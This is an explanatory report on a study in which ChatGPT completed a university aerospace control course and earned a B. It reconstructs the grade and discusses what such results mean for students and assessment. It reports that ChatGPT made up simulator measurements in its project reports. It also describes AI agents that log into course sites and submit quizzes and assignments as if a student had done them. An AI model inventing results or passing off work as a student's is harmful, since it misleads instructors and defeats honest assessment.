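# Can a Language Model Pass a University Engineering Course with Minimal Effort, and What Would the Grade Show?

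## What does it mean for a language model to pass an engineering course?

In the fall of 2024, three researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign had ChatGPT do the graded work of a third-year aerospace control systems course with almost no human help. ChatGPT scored 82.24 percent, a B, while the class averaged 84.99 percent (Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik, 2025, *The Lazy Student's Dream*).

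Control engineering means making a machine do what its designer wants, such as holding an aircraft at a set altitude. In a simplified example, suppose an aircraft's nose is x degrees away from where the pilot wants it, and the error, left alone, grows at a rate of 2x degrees per second. A motor can apply a correction u, so that dx/dt = 2x + u. If the engineer makes the correction proportional to the error, u = −kx, the equation becomes dx/dt = (2 − k)x, and the error dies away only when k is greater than 2.

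An auto-graded question has one correct answer, so software can mark it at once. For example, the answer to "What is the smallest whole number k that works?" is 3. An open-ended project has no single right answer. It might ask students to choose k for an aircraft with a weak motor and a noisy sensor, and to defend their choice in a report.

### From a pasted question to an answer

A language model is a program that has learned, from large amounts of text, to answer written prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

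A language model is first trained to predict missing words. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." The model's predictions are close to random at first. Training adjusts its parameters, the large set of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well across a huge volume of text. Developers then train it further toward the answers they want. For mathematics and code, they can reward answers that a computer verifies as correct, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever produced them. Auto-graded homework questions are nearly the same kind of task, which is one reason to expect models to do well on them.

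When somebody pastes in a question, the software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model calculates a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Newer "reasoning systems" work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, which has helped most in mathematics, coding and science. An agent is a language model that acts by itself over many steps, for example by opening web pages, running code and submitting files.

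The same question can get different answers, mainly because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Answers can vary even when the software always takes the most likely token, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

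A single answer is therefore one of many the model could have given. The Illinois researchers ran each question three times and found that the wording changed from run to run but the scores hardly did.

### What engineering courses grade

Engineering courses usually grade some mix of homework, exams, projects and laboratory work, and instructors want different things from each.

Homework is mostly for practice. In the Illinois course, AE 353, students do about 20 assignments on PrairieLearn, a website that generates variants of each question and marks the answers immediately. *Grading Homework as Formative Assignments*, a paper from a 2022 engineering education conference, argues that students start homework before they have mastered the material, because the homework is meant to help them master it. A homework mark is therefore weak evidence of mastery, even when the student did every problem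 honestly.

A supervised exam is taken in person, under watch, with outside help barred. It measures what a student can do alone in limited time. The rules on materials and tools vary. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's spring 2026 syllabus, *AE 353* (2026), originally set two 50-minute paper midterms that allowed any written material but no computational tools. A note added mid-semester allowed all materials and tools. Some exams are unsupervised. Both exams in Georgia Tech's *AE 3531* (2026), a comparable course on control, are take-home and open-book.

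AE 353 assesses design through three projects. Students have at least two weeks for each one and submit Python code and a written report. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025), which accredited US engineering programs must meet, defines engineering design as an iterative process that includes generating several solutions, checking them against requirements and making trade-offs. A project mark should reflect that kind of judgment as well as working code.

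*The Fundamental Objectives of Engineering Instructional Laboratories* (Feisel and Rosa, 2005) lists thirteen aims for laboratory work. Some are analytical, such as judging where a theoretical model stops matching measured behavior. Others are physical, such as operating tools, using one's senses to notice a problem, and finding a faulty part and re-engineering around it. A chatbot that returns text cannot do the physical tasks by itself. AE 353 has no graded laboratory component, so a B in the course is not evidence of laboratory skill.

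### From marks to a letter

The course grade is a weighted average, the sum of wᵢmᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of part i of the course and mᵢ is the student's mark on it. In spring 2026, AE 353 gives homework a weight of 20 percent, midterms 30, projects 30 and the final exam 20. A total of 90 or higher earns some kind of A, the 80s a B, the 70s a C and the 60s a D, and anything below 60 fails. The instructor does not round or curve grades.

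Here is an invented student under those weights, excellent at questions with fixed answers and weak at design:

| Part | Weight | Mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 20% | 94 (A) | 18.8 |
| Midterms | 30% | 91 (A−) | 27.3 |
| Final exam | 20% | 92 (A) | 18.4 |
| Projects | 30% | 62 (D) | 18.6 |
| Total | 100% | | 83.1 (B) |

This is compensatory grading, in which strong work in one part makes up for failing work in another. With the other marks unchanged, the student could fail the projects with a 52 and still get a B−. A student who handed in no projects at all would finish with 64.5, a D.

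ChatGPT earned a B overall, with an A on structured questions and a 62 on open-ended ones, according to the university's own news story, *Using ChatGPT, students might pass a course, but with a cost* (Levey Larson, 2025).

The letter grade also depends on how instructors weight each part of the course. Georgia Tech's *AE3531 RLI Syllabus Summer 2026* (2026) weights homework at 50 percent, a quiz at 25 and the final at 25. If all three used the same sort of fixed-answer questions, the invented student's marks would average about 93, an A on the Illinois scale, though the student's ability would be the same.

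Instructors also choose whether to average scores. In 2021, AE 353 at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign guaranteed a B to students who completed every item on a list of requirements. When a grade requires every item, a high exam score can't make up for a missing project.

### Three claims in one headline

"AI passes engineering course" can mean that a model answered enough of the questions correctly. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) uses the word "grade" in this way. The researchers rated each of a model's solutions to course problems on a scale of mastery, converted the ratings to numbers and averaged them to get a letter grade. A model with 80 percent of its solutions at the top level, 10 percent at the next and 10 percent at the one below gets an A−. This grade summarizes the answers fairly, but it covers only the chosen problems.

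Saying that a model completed every graded item of a course is a bigger claim. The Illinois test aimed to have a model do this, with about 115 items. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), a study of a third-year algorithms course at ETH Zurich, had a stricter marking procedure, since the graders did not know which solutions came from students and which from GPT. But it tested GPT only on the take-home exams, not the in-person ones, so even a high score would not mean that GPT had completed the course.

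The claim most readers probably care about is that a student who relies on a model receives credit for the course. The Illinois study did not test this, because researchers operated ChatGPT and no student used it to take the course. ConsumerAffairs' *Can ChatGPT pass your college class?* nonetheless presented the study as finding that students with ChatGPT as their only study tool can still get a B, and Levey Larson's story draws much the same conclusion. The College Fix's headline, *ChatGPT earns B in college engineering course, U. Illinois study finds*, is closer to what happened. To get the same B, a student would need more than access to the model, most obviously a way to use it in an exam room.

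Evidence about actual students looks different. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) describes a mathematical economics class at Brown University whose professor, Roberto Serrano, allowed a take-home midterm for the first time. The average was 96, compared with averages between the 60s and the 80s in earlier classes, and many students answered one problem with the same oddly convoluted argument that ChatGPT produced. These results are hard to explain without heavy use of AI, but they come from one unsupervised exam, and a course grade requires more than that.

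Models have also improved since 2024. Constantin (2026) reports in *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* that an MIT committee concluded models can credibly do almost any undergraduate assignment. This is a very strong form of the "answers enough questions" claim, but it leaves open who gets the credit.

### "Rigorous" and "minimal effort"

Puthumanaillam and colleagues call AE 353 a rigorous course. Its mathematics is clearly demanding. The fall 2024 description, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *AE 353* (2024), lists systems of differential equations, a significant amount of linear algebra and optimal control. But mathematics can be hard for students and still follow a known method. "Rigorous" might instead mean that students face what ABET calls complex engineering problems. ABET's definition requires at least one feature from a list that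 includes "no obvious solution" and "many component parts or sub-problems," so a long exam question could qualify even if a textbook method solves every part. A model's success on such a question would be weaker evidence of engineering judgment than success on a problem with no obvious solution.

"Minimal effort" has a similar looseness. A minimal-effort protocol is a test rule under which the human only passes questions to the model and copies its answers out, without correcting them. Within that rule the human can do more or less:

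- In zero-shot prompting, the model gets the question once, with no examples and no second attempt.
- In multi-shot prompting, as the Illinois researchers use the term, it gets several attempts or follow-up prompts on the same task, some of them after hearing that an answer was wrong.
- In context-enhanced prompting, it gets the relevant lecture notes before the question, so somebody has to pick out the notes.

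The 82.24 percent came from context-enhanced prompting, the most laborious of these methods. Levey Larson writes of a student who makes no effort to learn the material, which is different from making no effort to operate the chatbot, because a student could spend long evenings uploading screenshots to ChatGPT and still learn no control theory.

### Two readings of a B

If the B is sound and every item counted, one can read it as evidence that the model can do control engineering about as well as an average third-year student. On a transcript, one can read the same B as evidence that a student has learned control engineering to about that level. Universities designed grades to measure what students have learned, not to test software.

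Treating a pass as evidence of the model's engineering ability assumes that success on the course's questions carries over to other engineering work. Teachers routinely make that assumption about people, with some justification, but it is weaker for models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their abilities "jagged," meaning that they vary widely from task to task, so a high mark on one kind of work is a weak guide to performance on another. A test can have construct validity for students, meaning that it measures the ability it is meant to measure, but lack it for a model. The questions, or near copies of them, may also have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination.

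Melkior Ornik, who taught the course and co-wrote the study, told The College Fix that its contrast between "pattern recognition" and "deep understanding" was meant to describe human learners. A student can use pattern recognition to solve familiar questions with different numbers, but needs deeper understanding to handle questions unlike any seen before. It is much harder to know what a model has seen before.

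Treating a grade as evidence about the student assumes that the student did the work, and that doing it took the knowledge the course teaches. That assumption is becoming less reliable. Greenwood (2026), in *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*, reports on a survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 US public research universities in which 37 percent said they used generative AI at least monthly and 9 percent said they used it to cheat. Students have reasons to underreport cheating, so the true share is probably higher than 9 percent. Richard Borcherds, a Berkeley mathematician and Fields Medal winner, now gives credit for handing homework in on time, whether or not the answers are right.

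In *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026), an AI examiner questioned 247 students in an operating systems course about specific lines of the code they had submitted. Students' academic standing correlated with their scores on the questioning but not with the scores for the quality of their code. This is an imperfect check on understanding, because academic standing is itself made up of grades. But a reader who had only the code would have learned little about which students were strong.

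A grade serves as a signal of an ability that others cannot observe directly. If a newer model earns an A on fresh questions from the same course, there is a stronger case that the model can do control engineering. The same result makes an A on a transcript weaker evidence of a graduate's ability for an employer who knows that students did much of the work at home, where they could have used the model.

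## What happened when ChatGPT did all the work of a control systems course?

Puthumanaillam and colleagues published their study in 2025 in the proceedings of a symposium on control education. Co-author Ornik was the course's professor and Puthumanaillam its teaching assistant, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Welcome to the AE-353!* (2024), and co-author Bretl had worked on its bank of homework questions. They therefore had every assignment and could compare ChatGPT with a real class. But they had also written many of the questions, and may have marked ChatGPT's answers.

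### What the course teaches

Engineers describe a moving machine with a list of numbers called its state. For an aircraft's nose, the state might be its angle and how fast the angle is changing. The equation dx/dt = 2x + u then becomes

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, with y = Cx

where x is the whole list, u is what the motors do and y is what the sensors measure. A, B and C are matrices, or grids of numbers. A describes how the machine moves when left alone, B how the motors affect it, and C which parts of the state the sensors pick up.

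Much of AE 353 is about these matrices. With the motors off, the state after t seconds is e^(At) times the starting state, so students learn to calculate the exponential of a matrix. If A is the number 2, an error of 1 degree grows to e², or about 7.4 degrees, in one second. Students also learn to check whether a system is controllable, meaning that the motors can drive it to any state, and whether it is observable, meaning that the whole state can be worked out from the sensor readings. Measuring only the angle is usually enough, because the speed follows from how the angle changes, but measuring only the speed leaves the starting angle unknown.

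Another topic is optimal control. A common method, the linear quadratic regulator, gives squared error a weight q and squared motor effort a weight r, and finds the correction that minimizes the weighted total over time. For dx/dt = 2x + u, the best correction is u = −kx with k = 2 + √(4 + q/r). If q is 5 times r, k is 5. If q is 32 times r, k is 8. Choosing q and r takes judgment about the machine and its purpose, but the rest is calculation.

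The projects require more of that judgment. In the first, described in the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Design Project #1 (CMG)*, students control a platform with a control moment gyroscope, a spinning wheel in a frame that can tilt. Tilting the wheel turns the platform. The International Space Station uses larger gyroscopes of this kind to control its orientation. Students receive the equations of motion and must bring the platform to rest at an angle they choose.

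The first step is to find an angle where the platform can rest. Setting the motor torque and all the speeds to zero leaves 7.36 sin θ = 0, so the platform angle θ must be 0 or 180 degrees. The next step is to linearize the equations, replacing curves with straight lines that fit well near the chosen angle. Near zero, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and one of the two equations shrinks to

1.16θ″ = 7.36θ + 4φ′

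where φ is the tilt of the wheel's frame and the marks stand for rates of change. At 10 degrees, using θ in place of sin θ is wrong by about half a percent. At 60 degrees it is wrong by about 21 percent. A controller designed with the simplified equations may therefore fail when the platform starts far from its target.

Students have to find out where their controller fails by running it from many starting positions in a simulator that uses the original equations. Under the assignment's instructions, one successful run is not enough. Students should then use the results to argue for or against using such gyroscopes on a future space mission.

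The third project, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Design Project #3 (Drone)*, is a race through a series of rings. The drone's state consists of twelve numbers, but the sensors give only noisy positions for four markers. Students need a controller, an observer that estimates the state from the measurements, and a way of moving the target from one ring to the next, all working together. They submit code, a report and a video of the flight.

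### How the researchers ran the test

Homework questions made up 92 of the roughly 115 pieces of graded work, or about four fifths, but only a fifth of the grade. Some were multiple choice, with one or more correct answers, and the rest asked for a number or a short piece of Python code.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues ran the free version of ChatGPT alongside the class during the semester. Puthumanaillam told Levey Larson that it was "just an extra student in the class." The researchers identify the model only as GPT-4, which leaves some doubt about which model wrote each answer. In July 2024, Digital Trends reported that free users had limited access to GPT-4o and would drop to the smaller GPT-4o mini once they reached the limit. Anyone putting a whole course through a free account could have reached that limit often.

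The researchers gave ChatGPT the questions in three ways:

- They uploaded a screenshot. This is probably what a hurried student would do, but the model can misread symbols and diagrams.
- They retyped the question in simplified mathematical notation, for example "x_dot = A x + B u."
- They used context-enhanced prompting, with only the notes on the concepts the question tested.

For screenshots and retyped questions, the researchers tried both a single attempt and a multi-shot version, which varied by type of work. On homework, they told ChatGPT whether its answer was right or wrong and had it try again. For at least some multiple-choice questions, Puthumanaillam told Levey Larson, they gave it the correct option and then a variation of the same question. On exams, they sent follow-up prompts about checking the mathematics, and on projects, they had it write one section at a time.

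The notes and the question together were too long for one message, so the researchers split them up and counted all of these runs as multi-shot, which means there is no single-attempt score with notes.

The researchers followed fixed rules to turn ChatGPT's output into work a grader could mark. They took the first complete answer to each homework question and the first complete solution to each exam problem. They rewrote derivations in standard notation but kept the steps in order. They changed code only where Python's formatting required it, and edited reports only to meet the formatting rules.

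These rules keep the researchers' own knowledge of control theory out of the answers. It is less clear how they apply to the several attempts. "First complete answer" presumably means the first within each attempt, since otherwise the second attempt could not have raised the score. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also don't say whether they averaged the three runs of each question, but this matters little because the scores were so stable.

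### The scores

These are the main results when ChatGPT had the lecture notes. The last column shows how many points of the course grade ChatGPT gained or lost on each part relative to the class (the score difference multiplied by the part's weight).

| Type of work | Weight | ChatGPT | Class average | Effect on course grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 20% | 90.38 | 91.44 | −0.21 |
| Exams | 50% | 89.72 | 84.81 | +2.46 |
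| Projects | 30% | 64.34 | 80.99 | −5.00 |
| Overall | 100% | 82.24 | 84.99 | −2.75 |

ChatGPT scored about the same as the class on homework and almost 5 points higher on exams. Its overall grade was lower only because of the projects, where it scored more than 16 points below the class. With a project score of about 73.5, still well below the class average, it would have matched the class overall.

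The detailed scores, all in percent, show how much the prompting mattered:

| | Screenshot, one attempt | Screenshot, multi-shot | Retyped, one attempt | Retyped, multi-shot | With notes, multi-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework: one correct choice | 89.5 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| Homework: several correct choices | 85.3 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 |
| Homework: numerical | 82.4 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
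| Homework: code | 86.5 | 89.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 93.2 |
| Midterms | 85.3 | 87.5 | 86.7 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| Final: written | 83.0 | 84.1 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 86.5 |
| Final: auto-graded | 93.5 | 95.3 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Projects: code | – | – | 56.2 | 57.6 | 58.5 |
| Projects: report | – | – | 62.8 | 64.9 | 65.8 |

Retyping a question instead of uploading a screenshot added up to 2 points. Multi-shot prompting added 3 or 4 points on homework and about 1 or 2 on everything else. Lecture notes added another 1 or 2. These gains were consistent but small compared with the differences between kinds of work. With every form of help, the project code still scored only 58.5, while short coding exercises in the homework scored 86.5 from a screenshot alone.

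Puthumanaillam and colleagues write that neither screenshots nor multi-shot prompting improved the projects much. Their data support this only for multi-shot prompting, because they did not grade any projects done from screenshots.

The university's news item differs from the paper in some details. Levey Larson gives a class average of 84.85 instead of 84.99, and a score of 62 for open-ended work, where the paper has 64.34 for projects. The lower project score would bring the total to 81.5, a B−. Levey Larson also names two of the three authors and reports that the prompts used the exact wording the students received, which fits the questions entered as screenshots better than the retyped ones. These differences don't change the general result, and the paper is the better source for the numbers.

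### Rebuilding the grade

The paper gives the scores but not how they combine. The weights in the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's spring 2026 syllabus are a good guess, because Ornik's fall 2022 syllabus for the same University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign course has identical ones. Putting the midterms and final together as exams gives, for ChatGPT,

0.20 × 90.38 + 0.50 × 89.72 + 0.30 × 64.34 = 18.08 + 44.86 + 19.30 = 82.24

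and for the class,

0.20 × 91.44 + 0.50 × 84.81 + 0.30 × 80.99 = 18.29 + 42.41 + 24.30 = 84.99 (after rounding).

Both match the published totals to the second decimal place, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Only one set of three weights adds up to 100 percent and produces both totals, and solving for it gives 20.0, 50.0 and 30.0. On the grade scale in both syllabi, ChatGPT and the class average each get a plain B.

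The project score also splits into parts. ChatGPT got 58.5 for code and 65.8 for reports, and

0.20 × 58.5 + 0.80 × 65.8 = 64.34

so the report seems to have counted for 80 percent. That weight is an inference from the numbers. The published marking scheme for the first project is close to it but not the same: 60 percent for completing the requirements and describing the results, 15 for formatting and 25 for working code. A 25/75 split would give 63.98. The later projects may have put less weight on code, and the difference is worth only about a tenth of a point in the final grade.

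The same arithmetic gives rough weights for the other parts. ChatGPT's homework total of 90.38 is lower than its score on three of the four question types, so numerical questions, its weakest type, must have carried at least 60 percent of the homework marks. For the exam total to be 89.72, the auto-graded part must have been about 28 percent of the final.

By these estimates, ChatGPT would have earned about 79, a C+, with retyped questions and one attempt at each. Several attempts would have raised the score to about 81, a B−. Only the runs with lecture notes reached a plain B. Puthumanaillam and colleagues say the study simulates a student who simply copies and pastes questions into ChatGPT. Based on their scores, that student would have passed the course, but probably with a C+.

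### What went wrong in the projects

Puthumanaillam and colleagues print a sample from ChatGPT's report on the gyroscope project. It gives a settling time of 2.3 seconds (how long the platform takes to come to rest near its target) and an overshoot of at most 4.2 percent (how far it swings past the target before settling). A student would get these numbers by running the simulator and measuring. The researchers label them as hallucinated, meaning ChatGPT made them up.

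The sample then attributes poor behavior at large angles to the "state-space representation" and suggests quaternions. Quaternions are useful for describing rotation in three dimensions, but this platform turns about a single axis. The linearization is a more obvious candidate because the approximation gets worse as the angle grows, and a student who had followed the project's steps would have good reason to check it first. The sample also recommends several advanced control methods from outside the course. They are real methods, but naming them doesn't explain why or where this controller fails.

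The reports were better at describing methods and presenting results than at analyzing the results critically or justifying the design. Many followed the same template of an observation, a technical analysis and some recommendations, regardless of the project's requirements. This probably lost a lot of marks in projects where the main task was to find the limits of one's own controller.

Puthumanaillam gave Levey Larson another example of hallucination: ChatGPT used the term "quasi periodic oscillations," which appeared nowhere in the course material. This is weaker evidence than the invented measurements because the term has a real meaning in dynamics. ChatGPT may have used it incorrectly, or it may just have been out of place in an undergraduate report.

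The code usually did the basic job, but it was inefficient or needlessly complicated, handled errors badly, and failed when separate parts had to work as one system. In the drone project, for example, an observer can be correct by itself and still give the controller estimates too late or in the wrong form. The pattern was milder in the homework, where ChatGPT did better on questions about one concept than on questions that combined several.

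A score of 58.5 is still surprisingly low for code that basically worked, since the only published criterion for the first project is "submission of working code." Either ChatGPT's code failed more often than the description suggests, or the grader also marked the code's quality. Puthumanaillam and colleagues do not break down the score.

Ornik told The College Fix that ChatGPT probably did worse on complex tasks because it had not trained on enough similar examples. The study can't confirm this. The projects were less familiar than the homework, but they were also much longer, depended on a simulator, and included reports that a person had to judge. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and the researchers did not test them separately. It is even harder to tell whether the errors show a lack of understanding.

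### A final exam made of old questions

The auto-graded part of the final consisted of homework questions with new numbers. The written part was mostly midterm problems with small changes. Students had already received the midterm solutions, so Puthumanaillam and colleagues also gave them to ChatGPT. This barely improved its score, though they report no figure.

They conclude that ChatGPT was limited in its ability to use a worked solution to solve a similar problem. That may be right, but ChatGPT was already getting about 86 percent on these problems. It may have known the methods and lost marks through algebra slips or missing steps, which a worked solution would not necessarily prevent. A breakdown of the lost marks would help decide between the two explanations.

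ChatGPT scored 97.4 on the auto-graded part of the final, higher than on any type of homework question, although the questions came from the homework. The same was true of every prompting method. Levey Larson's interview with Puthumanaillam offers little evidence that ChatGPT had improved with practice. Puthumanaillam said that it did better on a variation of a question after a correction, but that its homework scores stayed at about 90 to 92 percent over the semester. Perhaps the instructors picked easier homework questions for the final.

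Reusing questions on the final is reasonable because it rewards students who learn what they got wrong. But it also means that the final adds little to what the homework and midterms showed about ChatGPT. If we leave out the final and rescale the other weights, ChatGPT's grade is 80.4, a B−.

### How firm is the B?

Puthumanaillam and colleagues do not say who graded ChatGPT's work, or whether the graders knew it was ChatGPT's. Puthumanaillam may have graded some of it himself, since the drone project's instructions told students to contact him, as teaching assistant, about their submissions. Describing ChatGPT as an extra student might suggest that its work was graded along with everyone else's, but not that the grading was blind. Even a grader who had not been told might have recognized the template and the jargon.

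Software marked the homework and the auto-graded part of the final, which together made up about a quarter of the grade. People presumably marked most of the rest. If they were too generous to ChatGPT by 3 points on average, the correct grade would be a C+, whereas they would have to have been too harsh by more than 10 points for it to be an A− instead of a B. The pass is much less likely to depend on a marking error, because ChatGPT would still have finished with 62.9, a D, if it had received a zero on every project.

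Bonus points could have affected the comparison with the class. The researchers left early-submission bonuses out of ChatGPT's score, but they do not say whether the class averages include them. In the drone project, students could earn 7 percent for submitting two days early and up to 8 more points for a fast drone. If the class averages include bonuses and every student earned 7 extra points on all three projects, removing those points would lower the class's project average to about 74, still almost 10 points above ChatGPT's. The class's overall average would fall to about 82.9, less than a point above ChatGPT's.

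The class is also an imperfect measure of what people can do without AI, because students were allowed and encouraged to discuss homework and projects with one another, and some may have used ChatGPT themselves. The researchers assumed from the start that students would use it. This problem is smallest for the midterms, which students in this course normally take in person.

The study covers one course in one semester and tests one product, whose underlying models have since been replaced. Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their findings to AE 353 in fall 2024. They suggest more project work because students did clearly better than ChatGPT on projects, based on a 16-point gap across three assignments, measured with a free chatbot from 2024.

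## How little effort did it take, and could an enrolled student have done the same?

ChatGPT's best result, 82.24 percent, depended on hand-picked lecture notes and follow-up prompts. The researchers had taught the course or helped to build it, so they knew which notes were relevant to each question. A student who had skipped the lectures might have had to guess which ones to use.

### The grade with one attempt per question

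A student who only copied and pasted would have used neither the notes nor the follow-ups. The estimate of about 79 percent for this case is based on Puthumanaillam and colleagues' runs with retyped questions and one attempt each. The simplest way to calculate it is to subtract what each part loses from the published scores with notes.

Scores on the four types of homework question fall by 5.3, 5.4, 5.1 and 5.0 points, so the homework score falls by about 5.2 whatever the mix of questions. Midterm scores fall by 3.1 points and the two parts of the final by 2.7 and 2.6, so the exam score falls by about 2.9. Project code scores fall by 2.3 points and report scores by 3.0, so the project score falls by about 2.9 if reports count for 80 percent of it.

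| Part | Weight | With notes | Retyped, one attempt | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 20% | 90.38 | about 85.2 | 17.04 |
| Exams | 50% | 89.72 | about 86.8 | 43.40 |
| Projects | 30% | 64.34 | about 61.5 | 18.45 |
| Total | 100% | 82.24 | | 78.89 (C+) |

The weights inside each part, such as the 80 percent for reports, are inferences, but they make little difference. The total would be 79.3 if each part lost only as much as its least affected component, and 78.7 if each lost as much as its most affected one. Both are a C+, since a B− starts at 80.

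Uploading screenshots takes even less effort than retyping the questions. The researchers graded no projects done that way, but using the project marks from the retyped questions gives a total of about 78, on the line between a C and a C+. Retyping therefore raised ChatGPT's total by about three or four points, which turns a C+ into a B but doesn't change whether it passed.

Even the laborious method was much less work than taking the course. Puthumanaillam told Levey Larson that a student might need 20 minutes for a question that ChatGPT answers in less than 20 seconds. Over 92 homework questions, that is about 31 hours for the student and under 31 minutes for ChatGPT. If copying took two minutes per question, it would add about three hours over the semester. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Syllabus* for spring 2025, when Bretl taught AE 353, gives an expected workload of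 about nine hours a week, including lectures.

Repeated attempts at homework also take little effort, because PrairieLearn shows immediately whether an answer is right. The projects take more work, because somebody has to run the simulator, record the drone's flight and typeset the report in LaTeX. "Minimal effort" is a fair description of the effort to learn control theory, but it understates the labor behind the B.

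### The exams

Half of the course grade comes from exams, and a student would normally have to take those without ChatGPT.

Under the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's original spring 2026 syllabus, students take both midterms and the three-hour final in person. The midterms are on paper, and part of the final may be on PrairieLearn. Students may bring any written material to all three exams, and computational tools to the final. They may not communicate with each other or the outside world, which rules out an online chatbot.

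Ornik set the same rules in the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's fall 2022 syllabus, which predates ChatGPT. The study took place between these two versions, in fall 2024. That semester's archived course site gives no exam rules. But Ornik was again the instructor, and the university's class schedule lists three meetings a week in a campus lecture room, so the fall 2024 exams were probably in person as well. Bretl's spring 2025 exams took place in a proctored computer facility, though they counted for only 20 percent of the grade.

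If this is right, ChatGPT's 89.72 on the exams was never available to a student who relied on it. Such a student could have copied only the homework and the projects, which gives

0.20 × 90.38 + 0.30 × 64.34 = 18.08 + 19.30 = 37.38

out of a possible 50 points. The student's own exam average, multiplied by 0.5, has to supply the rest. To reach 60 and pass, the student needs (60 − 37.38) / 0.5, or about 45 percent. The table gives the same calculation for higher grades, and for an imagined newer model that scores 95 percent on all the coursework.

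| Course grade | Exam average needed with ChatGPT's 2024 coursework | Exam average needed with 95 percent on coursework |
|---|---|---|
| D− (60) | 45% | 25% |
| C− (70) | 65% | 45% |
| B− (80) | 85% | 65% |
| A− (90) | out of reach | 85% |

An enrolled student could probably have used ChatGPT to pass, but not to get a B without knowing the material. Even a B− would have required an exam score slightly above the class average of 84.81. To match ChatGPT's course grade of 82.24, the student would also have had to match its exam score.

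A student with average exam results would have gotten a lower grade by using ChatGPT for the coursework. ChatGPT's coursework scores combined with the class's exam average give a total of 79.8, a C+, while the class average was a B. In fall 2024, having ChatGPT do all the coursework raised a student's grade only if the student's own homework and projects would have averaged less than about 75 percent. But if a model scored 95 on the coursework, the same student would finish with 89.9, a fraction of a point short of an A−.

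It may not be very hard to get 45 percent in AE 353 without having done the work. The final reuses homework and midterm problems with small changes, and students can bring written solutions to it. Neither syllabus sets a minimum exam mark, so a student can fail every exam and still pass the course.

There is some evidence from the mathematical economics class at Brown, where the take-home midterm had an average of 96. Gioino (2026), in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*, reports that Serrano then told the class that the final would be in person, and that only the final would count if the two sets of marks looked very different. Of the 86 students who had taken the midterm, 27 dropped the course, and 22 of those had scored 100. Of the 59 who sat the final, 19 failed, and the average was 48, the lowest in the course's history.

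A student with ChatGPT's 2024 coursework marks and an exam average of 48 would finish AE 353 with a total of 61.4, a D−. The comparison is rough, because the exams covered a different subject and some of the 59 students had presumably done their own work. But it suggests that students who rely heavily on a model could finish just above or just below the pass mark.

Students can still use AI in an exam room, though a paper midterm leaves less room for it than an exam on a computer. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (Akçapınar, 2026) analyzed logs from a proctored, in-person programming exam at a Turkish university. The rules barred students from copying questions, leaving the exam window or right-clicking. Of the 52 students, 23 did at least one of these things on five or more of the 25 questions. Thirteen of those 23 scored 80 or higher,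 while none of the other 29 scored above 76. This is suspicious but not proof, since the logs do not record whether anyone consulted a model.

### What agents add

In the Illinois study, people transferred about 115 pieces of work between the course and ChatGPT. An agent can do this itself. Its software shows a language model the current web page, the model chooses an action such as clicking a link or typing in a box, and the software performs the action and shows the model the next page. To complete a quiz, the agent logs in with the student's details, opens the quiz, answers each question and submits the answers.

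AE 353 is well suited to an agent because all of its homework is on PrairieLearn and students submit their projects through Canvas, a widely used course website. An agent that can navigate a course site can also find the lecture notes, see when PrairieLearn marks an answer wrong, and try again. Roughly these steps raised ChatGPT's grade from a C+ to a B in 2024, when people had to do them by hand.

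Agents that can run code might also help with the projects. ChatGPT invented a settling time for the gyroscope platform, but an agent with access to the simulator could measure it. A measured value wouldn't necessarily lead to a good argument about where the controller fails, but it would remove one obvious reason for the low marks.

Products and tests of this kind began to draw wide attention in fall 2025. One simple tool was a "Homework Help" button in Google's Chrome browser, which the University of Missouri System (2025) described as scanning a page and answering the questions on it. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills describes testing Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, in a free Canvas account with no real students, where it started on the quizzes immediately. Faculty at California's community colleges reported the same behavior in their own courses,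 according to CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the state's shared online college network. They said agents could complete quizzes, discussions and assignments, and that the work looked mostly like a person's.

In February 2026 a startup went further and sold an agent, Einstein, that would attend lectures, write papers, take tests and join class discussions on Canvas, according to 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*. NeuroDojo (2026), a blog by a university teacher, quotes the product page of an agent it doesn't name. According to that page, the student links a Canvas account once, and the agent then logs in, reads the assignments and submits the work. After this setup, the student's remaining effort is close to zero.

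A product page is advertising, and a demonstration on one quiz covers far less than a semester. Developers of agents also use Canvas as a test site. For example, *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026), a study of how to make agents cheaper to run, uses 45 tasks on a mock course, such as submitting a text entry for an assignment. These tasks test whether an agent can operate the site, not whether its answers deserve a good mark.

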